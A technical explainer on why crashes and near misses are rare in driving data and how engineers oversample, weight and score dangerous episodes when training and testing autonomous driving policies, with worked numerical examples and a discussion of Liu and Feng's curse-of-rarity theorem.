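# Oversampling near misses and crashes when training driving policies

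## Dangerous episodes in driving data and the ways to train on more of them

A driving policy is a learned function that maps what a vehicle observes to a planned trajectory or a control action such as braking. Engineers train it on a large number of episodes, which are continuous stretches of driving recorded on the road or produced in a simulator. Nearly all of this driving is uneventful. Crashes and near misses matter most for safety, but they are so rare in the data that a policy trained on the natural mix may learn very little about them. The usual remedy is oversampling, which means training the policy on dangerous episodes more often than they occur in real driving.

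Driving policies differ in how much of the driving task they handle. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* distinguishes modular systems, which have separate components for perception, planning and control, from end-to-end systems, which go straight from camera or radar measurements to low-level control actions. The rarity of dangerous episodes is a problem for both designs because both contain parts that learn from examples.

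### How a policy learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. For each recorded moment i, the data contain an observation oᵢ and the human driver's action aᵢ. Training adjusts the policy π to minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ measures how much the policy's action differs from the driver's. Every moment counts equally in that average, so if one moment in a million requires an emergency stop, a policy that never brakes hard can still reach a very low loss.

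The public datasets that researchers use for behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, contain few dangerous episodes. According to *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, sensor collections such as KITTI and Waymo's lack information about crashes and disengagements (when a test vehicle stops driving itself and a human takes over).

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy receives a reward for making progress and a penalty for hitting something, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward over time. The policy must crash before it can learn from its own crashes, so most of this training takes place in simulation. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, a study of learned braking in an open-source driving simulator, cites reviews warning that reinforcement learning without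 constraints can try out unsafe actions.

Because dangerous episodes are rare, imitation learning has few recordings of them to copy, and reinforcement learning in ordinary simulated traffic seldom incurs the penalty for a crash. Liu and Feng (2024) add in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that as a system becomes safer, it produces fewer safety-critical events, which makes further learning harder.

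### Crash, near miss and safety-critical state

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the vehicle, travelling 8 metres per second more slowly. If neither changes speed, the gap closes in two and a half seconds. If the policy starts to brake after half a second, at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle matches the other car's speed with almost 11 metres to spare. If it starts after a second and a half, less than 3 metres remain. If it starts after two seconds, the vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of about 4 metres per second.

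The last outcome is a crash. The late braking is a near miss, an episode in which the vehicle came close to a crash but avoided it. The timely braking is neither. All three episodes contain a safety-critical state, a moment at which some plausible behaviour of the road users could soon lead to a crash. That moment comes when the other car enters the lane, before anyone knows how the episode will end. Many safety-critical states lead to neither a near miss nor a crash, so a driving log will contain more of them than near misses.

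Near misses are especially useful for training. An imitation learner trained on a recording of a crash copies the mistake unless someone changes the label, but a recording of a near miss contains a manoeuvre that narrowly worked. A near miss can also expose a fault worth correcting. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that brakes late for a pedestrian but hits nobody. The paper also cites Cruise's recall of 300 robotaxis after a low-impact rear-end incident as a benefit of near-miss data, although the contact makes that incident a crash in the ordinary sense.

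Other studies use these terms just as inconsistently. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a study of simulated traffic, counts both crashes and near misses as safety-critical events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls a state critical if the estimated value of a future crash, averaged over the possible actions, is above zero. For near misses, each study sets its own numerical threshold. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on how short the time to a collision must be to indicate danger, except at very low values.

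### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test compares the policy's planned trajectory with a recording. If the human driver in the recording braked half a second after the cut-in, the plan that brakes a second later ends up 8 metres further forward than the human did, and the plan that brakes too late ends up 12 metres further forward. A score based on distance alone is somewhat worse for the second plan but does not show that it ends in a collision. The recorded traffic also does not react to the plan, so a small early error never grows into a large one.

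In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If it brakes late, the next observation shows the car ahead closer, and the episode can end in a crash. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* tested two driving agents this way in simulated highway traffic and scored them by accident rate. Closed-loop testing is more informative about safety, but a decent policy hardly ever crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, so measuring its accident rate takes a lot of driving. The same study found that adversarial traffic, in which other vehicles sometimes make dangerous moves, sped up the evaluation by several orders of magnitude at the same accuracy.

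### How rare the danger is

The best figures for human drivers come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths at 1.10 per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council estimates that there were about 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including the many small ones that never reach the police.

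| Event in US driving | Vehicle miles per event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Death (2025, early estimate) | about 91 million | NHTSA |
| Police-reported crash (2024) | about 533,000 | NHTSA |
| One vehicle's involvement in a police-reported crash (2024) | about 301,000 | NSC, citing NHTSA's count of vehicles |
| Crash of any kind, including unreported ones (2024) | about 251,000 | NSC |

Roads have since become slightly safer. NHTSA reported 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

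The third row of the table is the closest to a training set, because a policy learns from the viewpoint of one vehicle. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 301,000 miles takes about 10,000 hours to drive. If the useful part of a crash is the five seconds before impact, it makes up roughly one second in every seven million seconds of driving.

This rough estimate is similar to a figure from Liu and Feng, who write that imbalance ratios in safety-critical perception tasks often exceed a million to one. They cite earlier work for that ratio, and it applies to recognizing objects rather than making driving decisions. The ratio is worrying because, they write, the standard methods for rebalancing a dataset usually work only for ratios below a thousand to one. Such extreme rarity also makes the training signal very noisy.

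Crash rates at particular locations can differ greatly from the national average. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* examined one roundabout where the crash rate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, or one crash in about 5,100 miles. That is roughly a hundred times the national rate of police-reported crashes. The choice of where to collect data can therefore considerably change the share of dangerous episodes in it, even before any resampling.

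Near misses are more common than crashes, but how much more common is uncertain. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle test facility, states in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. Real driving has given a much smaller ratio. In one passage, Li and colleagues say that SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers in their own cars, captured on the order of hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. In another, they put the crashes at one to two thousand, mostly minor. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap between the simulated and real ratios, and the inclusion of very minor crashes may also contribute, so Liu's ratio is not a reliable guide to real driving.

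### Five ways to raise the share of danger

Engineers can search recorded driving for cut-ins that ended in hard braking or a human takeover, then train the policy on each of those recordings many times more often than on an uneventful one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use disengagements of vehicles that follow fixed routes, where the planner's failures cluster at spots such as unprotected left turns and busy merging points.

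Reinforcement learning often stores past attempts, and training can sample the cut-ins that ended in a crash more often than the rest. It can also start new episodes when the car cutting in crosses the lane line. Similarly, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* samples its initial states only from critical ones.

Data densification removes the uneventful miles before and after a cut-in and keeps the seconds when a crash was possible. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes its use on the data for simulated background vehicles, the cars that cut in. Researchers later applied the idea to the driving policy itself.

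In retrospective relabelling, engineers label actions after the outcome is known. If a cut-in ends in a crash, they go back and mark the late braking, or the second of inaction before it, as a mistake. *ScenePilot* (2026) does something related with a risk estimate. The target for each frame includes a discounted part of the estimated risk in the next frame, so a collision raises the estimated risk of the frames leading up to it.

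A simulator can generate cut-ins that aren't in any driving log, and it can make the other car move in later and closer until the policy can barely handle them. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) alternates between training the background vehicle to force near misses and training the policy to escape them.

These methods can be combined, and they have different limits. Recorded episodes are real, but someone has to find them. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's shadow mode, which looks for events of interest by comparing what the human driver did with what the automated system would have done, and they note that the literature gives no details of it. Collections of recorded crashes tend to be small and coarsely labelled, with information such as the time of impact and the role of each vehicle, according to *RCG* (2025). Few include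 the full trajectories that most methods for learning driving behaviour need. A simulator can supply any number of trajectories, but its cut-ins are only as realistic as its model of the driver who makes them. *RCG* tries to combine the two sources by using approximately annotated real crashes to guide the generation of simulated ones.

### What the evidence has to settle

A policy trained on ten thousand cut-ins should handle cut-ins better, but it may not crash less in rare situations it wasn't trained on, such as a lorry shedding its load. Its performance there matters more, because no training set will contain every way to crash. Liu calls this difficulty a "seesaw problem", in which engineers train a system to fix one fault, and later another side of the same fault appears, or a completely new one. Engineers cannot detect this by testing on fresh copies of the training scenarios.

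The policy may also do worse in ordinary driving. Oversampling changes how often a given cue comes before danger in the training data, sometimes drastically. *SDC-Net*, a camera-based driving system, was trained on 80,000 simulated samples, of which 35,000 (44 percent) were crash samples. A policy that learns these frequencies may brake whenever a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, and needless hard braking annoys passengers and raises the risk of a collision from behind.

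Published results do not always separate these two questions. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a study of training against adversarial traffic, does report crash rate alongside route completion, the share of the route that the vehicle covers. In one comparison, the paper's own method did better on both measures than a policy trained on replayed traffic, with a crash rate of 11.80 percent against 18.65 and route completion of 79.30 percent against 73.69. But one measure can improve while the other worsens. A variant with a static sampler had fewer crashes than plain adversarial training (14.70 against 15.95 percent) but also lower route completion (74.47 against 75.73 percent), although the reported margins overlap. Route completion is also a crude measure of ordinary driving, since a vehicle can brake for no reason at every junction and still arrive.

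## Why rare crashes give a noisy training signal

Training improves a driving policy in many small steps, each using a small random sample of the data called a batch. If crashes take up one second in several million, almost every batch contains none. The ordinary moments in the batch still change the policy, mostly in random directions. Liu and Feng call this difficulty the curse of rarity and describe it mathematically for any neural network trained on rare events.

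### The gradient estimate from a batch

Training adjusts a neural network's many parameters θ to maximize the average of an objective f_θ(X) over samples X drawn from the natural distribution P. The objective comes from the reward in reinforcement learning and from the loss in imitation learning. The gradient μ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the average changes as that parameter changes.

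Nobody can average over all possible driving. The training program therefore computes the gradient Y = ∇_θ f_θ(X) for each of the n samples in a batch and takes the mean:

μ̃ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

This estimate is unbiased, so over many batches it averages to the true gradient, but a single batch can be far off. For one parameter, the typical error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of Y, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

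The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared gradient μ² divided by the squared typical error σ²/n. When the ratio is one, the typical error is as large as the gradient. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one step in six then moves the parameter the wrong way.

### Theorem 1

Liu and Feng divide all samples into ordinary ones, A, and critical ones, B. They then define a second estimate, which replaces every ordinary gradient with zero but still divides by the full batch size:

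μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1_B(Xᵢ)

Here 1_B(X) equals 1 for a critical sample and 0 for an ordinary one. The theorem has one main condition, E_P[Y · 1_A(X)] = 0. Individual ordinary gradients can be large, but they must cancel out on average. Under that condition, Liu and Feng prove three results:

1. Both estimates have the true gradient μ as their mean.
2. For every parameter, the variance of μ̂ is no larger than the variance of μ̃.
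3. If the squared gradients are also independent of whether a sample is critical, the variance of μ̃ is at least 10^r times the variance of μ̂. The rarity r is −log₁₀ P(B), so r is 6 for events that make up one sample in a million.

Removing ordinary gradients leaves the mean unchanged because they average zero. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so it cannot rise, since removing samples can only lower the mean of the squares. Under independence, E[Y² · 1_B] equals P(B) · E[Y²], so the new mean of the squares is P(B) times its original value, and the new variance is at most P(B) times its original value.

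Liu and Feng defend the independence assumption by pointing out that networks usually start from random parameters, so early in training the size of a gradient has little to do with how dangerous the situation is. They add that practical use does not strictly require the assumption.

Liu and Feng also describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. Since r is a logarithm, this means that an event ten times rarer makes the bound ten times larger. This growth depends on the variance of μ̂ staying roughly constant as events become rarer, which they expect. But if critical gradients keep the same size, that variance shrinks because μ̂ then consists almost entirely of zeros, and the noise grows only relative to the signal. Liu and Feng use this relative measure in a 2022 preprint of the same article and warn that a tiny μ makes the signal-to-noise ratio tiny too.

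### One critical sample in a million

In a made-up example with a single parameter, one sample in a million is critical. Gradients from ordinary samples have mean 0, gradients from critical samples have mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. The true gradient, the mean over all samples, is then 10⁻⁶.

If training uses every sample, the variance per sample is almost exactly 1, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary driving. A signal-to-noise ratio of one requires 1/n = (10⁻⁶)², so n is 10¹², or a trillion samples, of which about a million are critical.

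Setting the ordinary gradients to zero leaves the mean at 10⁻⁶. The mean square falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶, because critical gradients have a mean square of 2 and make up a millionth of the data. About 2 million samples are then enough. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of 500,000 instead of the theorem's million, because critical gradients in this example are somewhat larger than ordinary ones, which violates the independence assumption.

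Those 2 million samples contain only two critical ones on average. Zeroing removes the noise from ordinary driving but does not add critical events, so developers still have to drive or simulate all 2 million samples to find those two.

A heavier crash penalty has the same limit. Suppose it makes the critical gradients a thousand times larger, with mean 1000 and standard deviation 1000. Reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of one then takes about 3 million samples with all the data, or 2 million if the non-critical gradients are zeroed. Zeroing helps little here because most of the noise comes from the critical samples.

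Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, had already described this limit. If a crash has probability p, a learner needs 1/p driving sequences on average before it sees one. The crash penalty must also be large. Suppose sequences without a crash score between −1 and 1, and a crash scores −r. Crashes then lower the average score by only pr, so unless r is much greater than 1/p, training may favour a policy that crashes occasionally but completes more overtaking manoeuvres. But with a penalty that large, the variance of the score is about pr², which is more than a billion for their example of p = 10⁻⁹. They conclude that numerical adjustments cannot solve the problem, and they instead enforce safety through fixed constraints on the planned trajectory, outside the learned part of the system.

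### Importance weights

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to draw critical ones more often. To keep the natural average, training multiplies each sample's gradient by an importance weight:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of example x in real driving, and Q(x) is its probability in the training sample. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses the same ratio, P(x)/Q(x), for vehicle testing. The simulator samples dangerous events more often than they occur in real driving, and weighting by the ratio corrects the result for this oversampling.

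Suppose that half of all draws are critical. Each critical draw then gets a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and each ordinary draw gets a weight of almost exactly 2. If training sets the ordinary gradients to zero, the mean is still 10⁻⁶ and the variance per draw is 3 × 10⁻¹², so three draws give a signal-to-noise ratio of one.

If training keeps the gradients from ordinary driving, their weight of 2 amplifies their noise. The variance per draw rises to about 2, so a signal-to-noise ratio of one takes 2 × 10¹² draws, twice as many as with natural sampling, even though half the draws are now critical.

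| Sampling | Ordinary gradients | Variance per sample | Samples for a ratio of one | Critical samples among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Kept | 1 | 10¹² | 1 million |
| Natural | Set to zero | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 million | 2 |
| Half critical, weighted | Set to zero | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Half critical, weighted | Kept at weight 2 | 2 | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹² |

So in this example, oversampling with correct weights reduces the noise only if training also discards the ordinary gradients. Omitting the weights would avoid amplifying the noise, but the policy would then train as if half of all driving were dangerous.

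The three draws in the table also assume that a simulator or a labelled archive can supply critical samples on demand, and that engineers know how often such samples occur naturally. If their estimate is ten times too high, the gradients from critical samples get ten times too much weight. This only makes the steps larger if the objective counts nothing but crashes, but if it also counts ordinary driving, the error shifts the balance between ordinary driving and crashes.

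Weighting also requires that the training distribution can produce every relevant event. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) notes that the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling distribution Q covers everything that the original distribution P can produce. If the simulator never generates a lorry shedding its load, weighting cannot account for that event. The same paper explains that engineers cannot use the best possible Q because constructing it would require the collision probability they want to estimate.

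In testing, importance weights can correct for very strong oversampling. Feng, Sun and colleagues used them in simulated adversarial highway traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The vehicle under test crashed in about one episode in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so the average crash needed a weight of about 1/20,000. The weighted estimates of the crash rates matched those in natural traffic within the precision of the test.

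### Why crash data alone will not do

In the 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn that the obvious choice for B, the set of crashes, may not work. If the objective depends on the crash rate, they argue, B must also contain near misses, because an accurate gradient has to account for both penalties and rewards.

In an invented example, 1,000 recorded drivers face similar cut-ins. Of the 900 who brake, 90 crash. Of the 100 who do not, 90 also crash. A dataset of crashes alone contains 90 drivers who braked and 90 who did not, so braking appears to make no difference. Including the 820 avoided crashes, 810 of them with braking, shows that braking reduced the risk of a crash from 90 percent to 10 percent.

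The argument is weaker for some forms of reinforcement learning. In the basic policy-gradient method that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, the gradient for an episode is its total reward multiplied by a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities. If a crash scores −1 and everything else scores 0, an avoided crash contributes nothing to the gradient. It does contribute when success earns a reward, or when the algorithm reduces variance by subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, which makes an avoided crash count as better than expected.

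Liu and Feng point out that even a crash recording may be uneventful until another vehicle makes a dangerous move, and they would leave the uneventful part out of B.

### Near misses and Fisher information

Li and colleagues make a separate statistical case for near misses. They treat each time step as a random trial that ends in a crash with average probability p, and they put the crash probability at a given moment between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For this trial it is 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 1/p when p is small. With N independent samples, no unbiased estimate of p can have a variance below about p/N, so the relative standard error is at least

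1/√(Np)

If p is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10 percent takes 100 million samples, which contain about 100 crashes. The number of crashes determines the precision, regardless of how many uneventful samples there are.

Li and colleagues then add near misses, which they define as crash-free samples with a model-estimated crash probability above a threshold τ. If near misses make up a share α of the data, the share of informative samples rises from p to p + α, and they give the new relative error with N samples as about 1/√(N(p + α)). If near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes, reaching the same 10 percent error takes only about 100,000 samples.

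This calculation overstates the benefit. The smaller error applies to p + α, the combined frequency of crashes and near misses. Estimating the crash probability from it requires knowing how often such situations end in a crash, and crash data are still the most direct evidence of that. The threshold also depends on a model that can already estimate crash risk. Li and colleagues write that common near-miss measures, such as time to collision, are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute risk. Fisher information also falls as events become more common, according to their formula 1/p, although they claim it rises, and only the relative precision improves.

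A crash label can be noisy even when the recording is good. Two cut-ins with the same positions and speeds can end differently because of a driver's attention or a wet road, which the sensors may not capture. A near miss helps because it marks a situation as dangerous even though the driver avoided a crash.

### When ordinary driving matters too

Theorem 1 assumes that ordinary samples contribute nothing to the average gradient. Liu and Feng illustrate the theorem with the training of simulated background vehicles to challenge a vehicle under test. This example fits the assumption well because, if the objective depends only on crashes, long stretches of driving in which no crash is possible contain no information about the objective.

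Besides avoiding crashes, a driving policy has to make progress, keep to its lane, stop at red lights on empty roads and avoid jolting its passengers, and it learns nearly all of this from ordinary driving. In the merging task of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, the reward covers success, smoothness and the comfort of the surrounding traffic. Setting the gradients from ordinary driving to zero would remove much of what that policy is supposed to learn.

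Liu and Feng reply that the condition simplifies the theory and only needs to hold approximately. They write that it is enough for the average contribution of ordinary samples to be close to zero and far smaller than that of critical samples. They also say that the right definition of A and B depends on the task and needs more research.

When critical events are this rare, ordinary gradients can be zeroed safely only if their mean is extremely close to zero. In the worked example, the critical samples contribute 10⁻⁶ to the gradient. Suppose the ordinary gradients have a mean of 10⁻⁵. That is tiny compared with their standard deviation of 1, but it is ten times the critical contribution, so zeroing them would discard about 91 percent of the true gradient. The error would also be hard to detect, because measuring a mean that small against that much noise takes around 10 billion samples.

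The approximation is most plausible for a policy that already drives well in ordinary traffic, since its ordinary gradients should then roughly cancel. But as training on critical samples changes the policy, ordinary driving may get worse, and the ordinary gradients would begin to oppose the change. At the best compromise between the two, the full gradient is zero, so the ordinary and critical contributions are equal in size and opposite in direction. The approximation therefore fails at this optimum if the two conflict at all.

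An early experiment is consistent with this concern. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) trained a driving policy using only the gradients of samples in each batch whose loss exceeded a high threshold. The paper reports significantly better performance in rare events and describes the resulting agent as risk-averse, with some loss of performance in common driving. The method selected samples by loss rather than danger, so it does not test Theorem 1 directly, but it also discarded the gradients of easy, mostly ordinary samples.

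### Long episodes with many vehicles

Engineers who want to keep ordinary driving in the objective can use importance weights without zeroing. In long episodes, however, the weights become unstable. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of all the choices in it. Feng and colleagues write it as

w = Π P(u(k) | s(k)) / Q(u(k) | s(k))

where s(k) is the traffic state at time step k and u(k) is the set of manoeuvres that the background vehicles choose. Small changes at each step multiply into enormous differences between episodes.

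*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the step weights are independent and follow the same distribution, the mean squared weight of an episode with T steps is the mean squared weight of one step raised to the power T. Suppose that a vehicle naturally chooses between two actions with equal probability, and a simulator shifts the odds to 55:45. The mean squared weight of one choice is then 1.01. The merging episodes of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues last about 250 steps, or 25 seconds, so the mean squared weight of a whole episode is about 12. If the simulator shifts the choices of eight vehicles in the same way, the mean squared weight of the episode rises to about 540 million.

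The mean weight is always 1, so a mean square of 540 million implies that almost every episode has a weight near zero and a few have very large ones. A training batch with such weights effectively contains a single episode. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) calls this weight degeneracy and gives an example with five samples in which one has nearly all the weight after six steps.

Capping the largest weights reduces the noise, but Chen and colleagues point out that it introduces bias. When the training data contain too many dangerous episodes, the largest weights usually belong to uneventful ones, so a cap gives ordinary driving less than its natural share.

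Shorter episodes also help. With the same eight vehicles but 25 steps instead of 250, the mean squared weight is about 7.5. But short segments with few road users leave out much of real traffic, and Liu and Feng write in the 2022 preprint that most testing methods based on importance sampling can handle only such segments.

A more targeted remedy is to change only the choices that matter. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a test environment that alters the critical variables at critical moments and leaves everything else natural. Every unaltered choice has the same probability in both distributions, so its weight is 1 and does not affect the product. If the simulator shifts the choices of one vehicle for one second, the mean squared weight of the whole episode is only 1.1, however long the episode lasts. The simulator can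 therefore make much stronger changes at those few moments. However, engineers must identify the critical moments beforehand, and any danger they miss remains as rare in the simulation as on the road.

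## Selecting and resampling dangerous episodes from recorded driving

Before engineers can oversample dangerous episodes, they have to find them in the recorded driving. Fleets record far more than people can watch, so a program gives each episode a danger score, and the policy trains more often on the high-scoring episodes. The choice of score matters as much as the resampling because the policy gets extra practice only with the kinds of danger that the score detects.

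### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Most scores start from distances and speeds. The time to collision (TTC) is how long two road users would take to touch if neither changed speed or direction. When one vehicle follows another, it is

TTC = gap / closing speed

In the earlier example, a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 8 metres per second more slowly. The TTC at that moment is 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds, however the episode ends. If the policy brakes after half a second at 6 metres per second squared, the TTC never falls below 2.0 seconds. If it waits a second and a half, the TTC falls to about 0.9 seconds. A program that flags episodes with a TTC below 1.5 seconds would keep the episode with late braking and discard the one with timely braking, although both contain the same safety-critical state.

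No threshold cleanly separates dangerous episodes from safe ones. Li and colleagues call values between about 1.0 and 2.5 seconds ambiguous and note that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely.

TTC also gives no warning when the closing speed is zero. A vehicle that follows 5 metres behind another, both at 25 metres per second, has an infinite TTC but is only 0.2 seconds behind. Engineers often add the time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. Another common measure is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. In the cut-in, the required deceleration starts at 1.6 metres per second squared and rises to 8 after two seconds without braking. The vehicle in this example brakes at only 6, so it crashes.

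Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the other reaching it:

PET = arrival time of the second − departure time of the first

If a cyclist clears the patch at 4.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. The two may never have been on a collision course, so TTC can miss the episode. But PET is known only afterwards, and it does not show how the gap arose. If a driver brakes violently to let the cyclist pass, the PET may still be a seemingly safe 3 seconds.

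### Scoring a whole scene

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, combine many such measurements in layers. They take the features of each road user on its own, such as speed, acceleration and how unusual its path is, and the features of each pair, such as TTC, headway and overlapping positions. They invert measures like TTC so that a larger number always means more danger. For road user i, with a fixed weight w for each feature v, the scores are

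individual score(i) = Σ w · max over time of v(i)

pair score(i, j) = Σ w · max over time of v(i, j)

trajectory score(i) = individual score(i) + Σ pair score(i, j) over all other road users j

The scene score is a weighted sum of the trajectory scores, adjusted for the number of road users so that a street does not score high just because it is busy. Stoler and colleagues took the weights from earlier work on analysing trajectory datasets and did not fit them to crash outcomes, so a scene with twice the score is not necessarily twice as risky.

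They then score each scene again as if a driver had been distracted. A program extends the road user's path along its lane at constant speed while everyone else moves as recorded, and they use the higher of the two trajectory scores. In the cut-in, the driver who brakes in time now scores high because the imagined distracted driver hits the other car. This finds skilful driving that the recorded distances would not reveal. It should also give high scores to some ordinary moments, since a distracted driver approaching a queue at a red light would crash too. Because the imagined driver always stays in lane at constant speed, the method does not cover mistakes such as swerving into an occupied lane.

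Stoler and colleagues tested the score on about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. They held out the top-scoring 20 percent and trained two models on the rest to predict road users' paths. For MTR, the stronger model, the collision rate of the predicted paths rose from 0.044 on ordinary scenes to 0.100 on the held-out ones, an increase of 127 percent. With a random split, the rate hardly changed. The increase was still 115 percent when the score used only the recorded paths, so including an imagined distracted driver added fairly little to the score's effect.

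### Learned difficulty scores

Engineers can also train a model to predict which episodes will be hard. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) did this at Waymo with existing data in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. Waymo routinely replays recorded segments in simulation with a new planner controlling the vehicle, and people review the problems that turn up. The researchers took 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not. They turned each segment into two top-down images, one of the vehicle's path and one of the road and other road users, and a neural network compressed these into a list of numbers. A second, small network learned to turn the list into a difficulty score between 0 and 1.

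The score ranks segments well. A new planner, trained by a different method, also crashed more often in segments with higher scores. It left the road and strayed from its route more often in them too, although the labels covered only collisions and near misses. The score is not a probability, however, because the researchers had kept only a tiny fraction of the uneventful segments and found the true rate of collisions too small to calibrate against reliably.

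A learned score depends on the planners that supplied the labels. If all of them handle a certain danger well in simulation, the labels give the model no basis for scoring it as difficult, even if a new policy would fail there. The images also show only what the recording vehicle's sensors detected, so they omit any pedestrian the sensors missed. Bronstein and colleagues note, among other limitations, that the labels don't account for collision severity.

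### Takeovers and disagreement

Takeovers by the safety drivers who supervise automated vehicles are a signal that is easier to collect. The log records when each takeover happens, so engineers can keep the seconds around it. The takeover can also supply a corrected label for training. But drivers take over for reasons unrelated to danger, such as impatience, and they sometimes intervene late. If both the driver and the policy overlook a hazard that happens to pass harmlessly, the log doesn't mark it. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* adds that a supervising driver's surprise or hesitation is hard to capture in words or in later reports, and proposes measuring it from brain signals.

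Disagreement between the policy and an expert can identify dangerous episodes even without a takeover. In *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2017), the learned policy drives, and the expert, a slower planning program, supplies the right action only where the policy's output deviates critically. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) combines the difference between policy and expert with the policy's confidence in its output. According to that paper, an expert relying on judgement alone would not collect enough near-collision states.

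Disagreement shows where the policy doesn't yet match the expert, but only some of those situations are dangerous. For instance, two drivers may disagree about which side of a parked van to pass when either side is safe. Disagreement also misses cases where both drivers make the same mistake.

### Do near misses resemble crashes?

Using near misses in place of crashes assumes that the two have similar causes. In the cut-in they clearly do, because the near miss and the crash differ only by half a second of delay. Li and colleagues describe how some drivers brake hard at a sudden obstacle while others swerve or freeze, and how this difference can decide whether they collide. Recordings of near misses can therefore show where crashes are likely.

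Other crashes have no such counterpart among the near misses. For example, a driver who falls asleep and runs off an empty road has no conflict with another road user. Drivers are also more likely to have reacted in near misses than in crashes. The choice of measure adds another bias. TTC and headway mostly pick out one vehicle following another, so a collection built on them will contain few conflicts at crossings.

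Naturalistic driving studies such as SHRP2 are the obvious place to test the assumption, but SHRP2 recorded few crashes, most of them minor, and Li and colleagues write that many of the recordings lack some of the synchronized sensor data. Comparing its near misses with its crashes can show whether near misses resemble minor crashes, but it can show much less about fatal ones. Police databases contain millions of crashes, including severe ones, but not the seconds before impact. Li and colleagues also report that the correlation between near-miss and crash counts varies with the context, the threshold and the study design.

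The difficulty model gives some indirect support, since situations where one set of planners crashed or nearly crashed were also difficult for another set. But it pooled near misses with collisions, so its results cannot show that near misses alone would have predicted that difficulty. The SafeShift score has a similar problem, because overlapping positions are one of its features.

On this evidence, near misses are a reasonable substitute for crashes in cut-ins and car-following, where a small, easily calculated change would turn a near miss into a crash. There is little reason to think near misses help with crashes in which a driver never reacted or only one road user was involved.

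### From scores to training batches

Once every episode has a score, engineers can either draw dangerous episodes more often or leave the sampling alone and multiply the loss on those episodes. The two methods are equivalent on average, but the contents of each batch differ greatly. Suppose one episode in a thousand is dangerous and a batch holds a hundred. Multiplying the dangerous losses by about a thousand gives both kinds of episode equal influence overall, but nine batches in ten contain no dangerous episode, and a batch that does contain one changes the policy enormously. If engineers instead draw dangerous episodes half the time, every batch contains about fifty.

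Stoler and colleagues weighted each road user's loss by its trajectory score and also gave the score to the model as an input. Together, these changes did not help. MTR's collision rate on the held-out dangerous scenes was 0.103 with them and 0.100 without them. Another part of their method, a loss that favours predicted paths without collisions, reduced the rate to 0.093 by itself and to 0.086 with the scores. The scores may therefore be useful when the loss also penalizes collisions, but the table gives no error margins, and the full method raised the average position error from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. The experiment tested only the prediction of other road users' paths, which is one component of a driving system.

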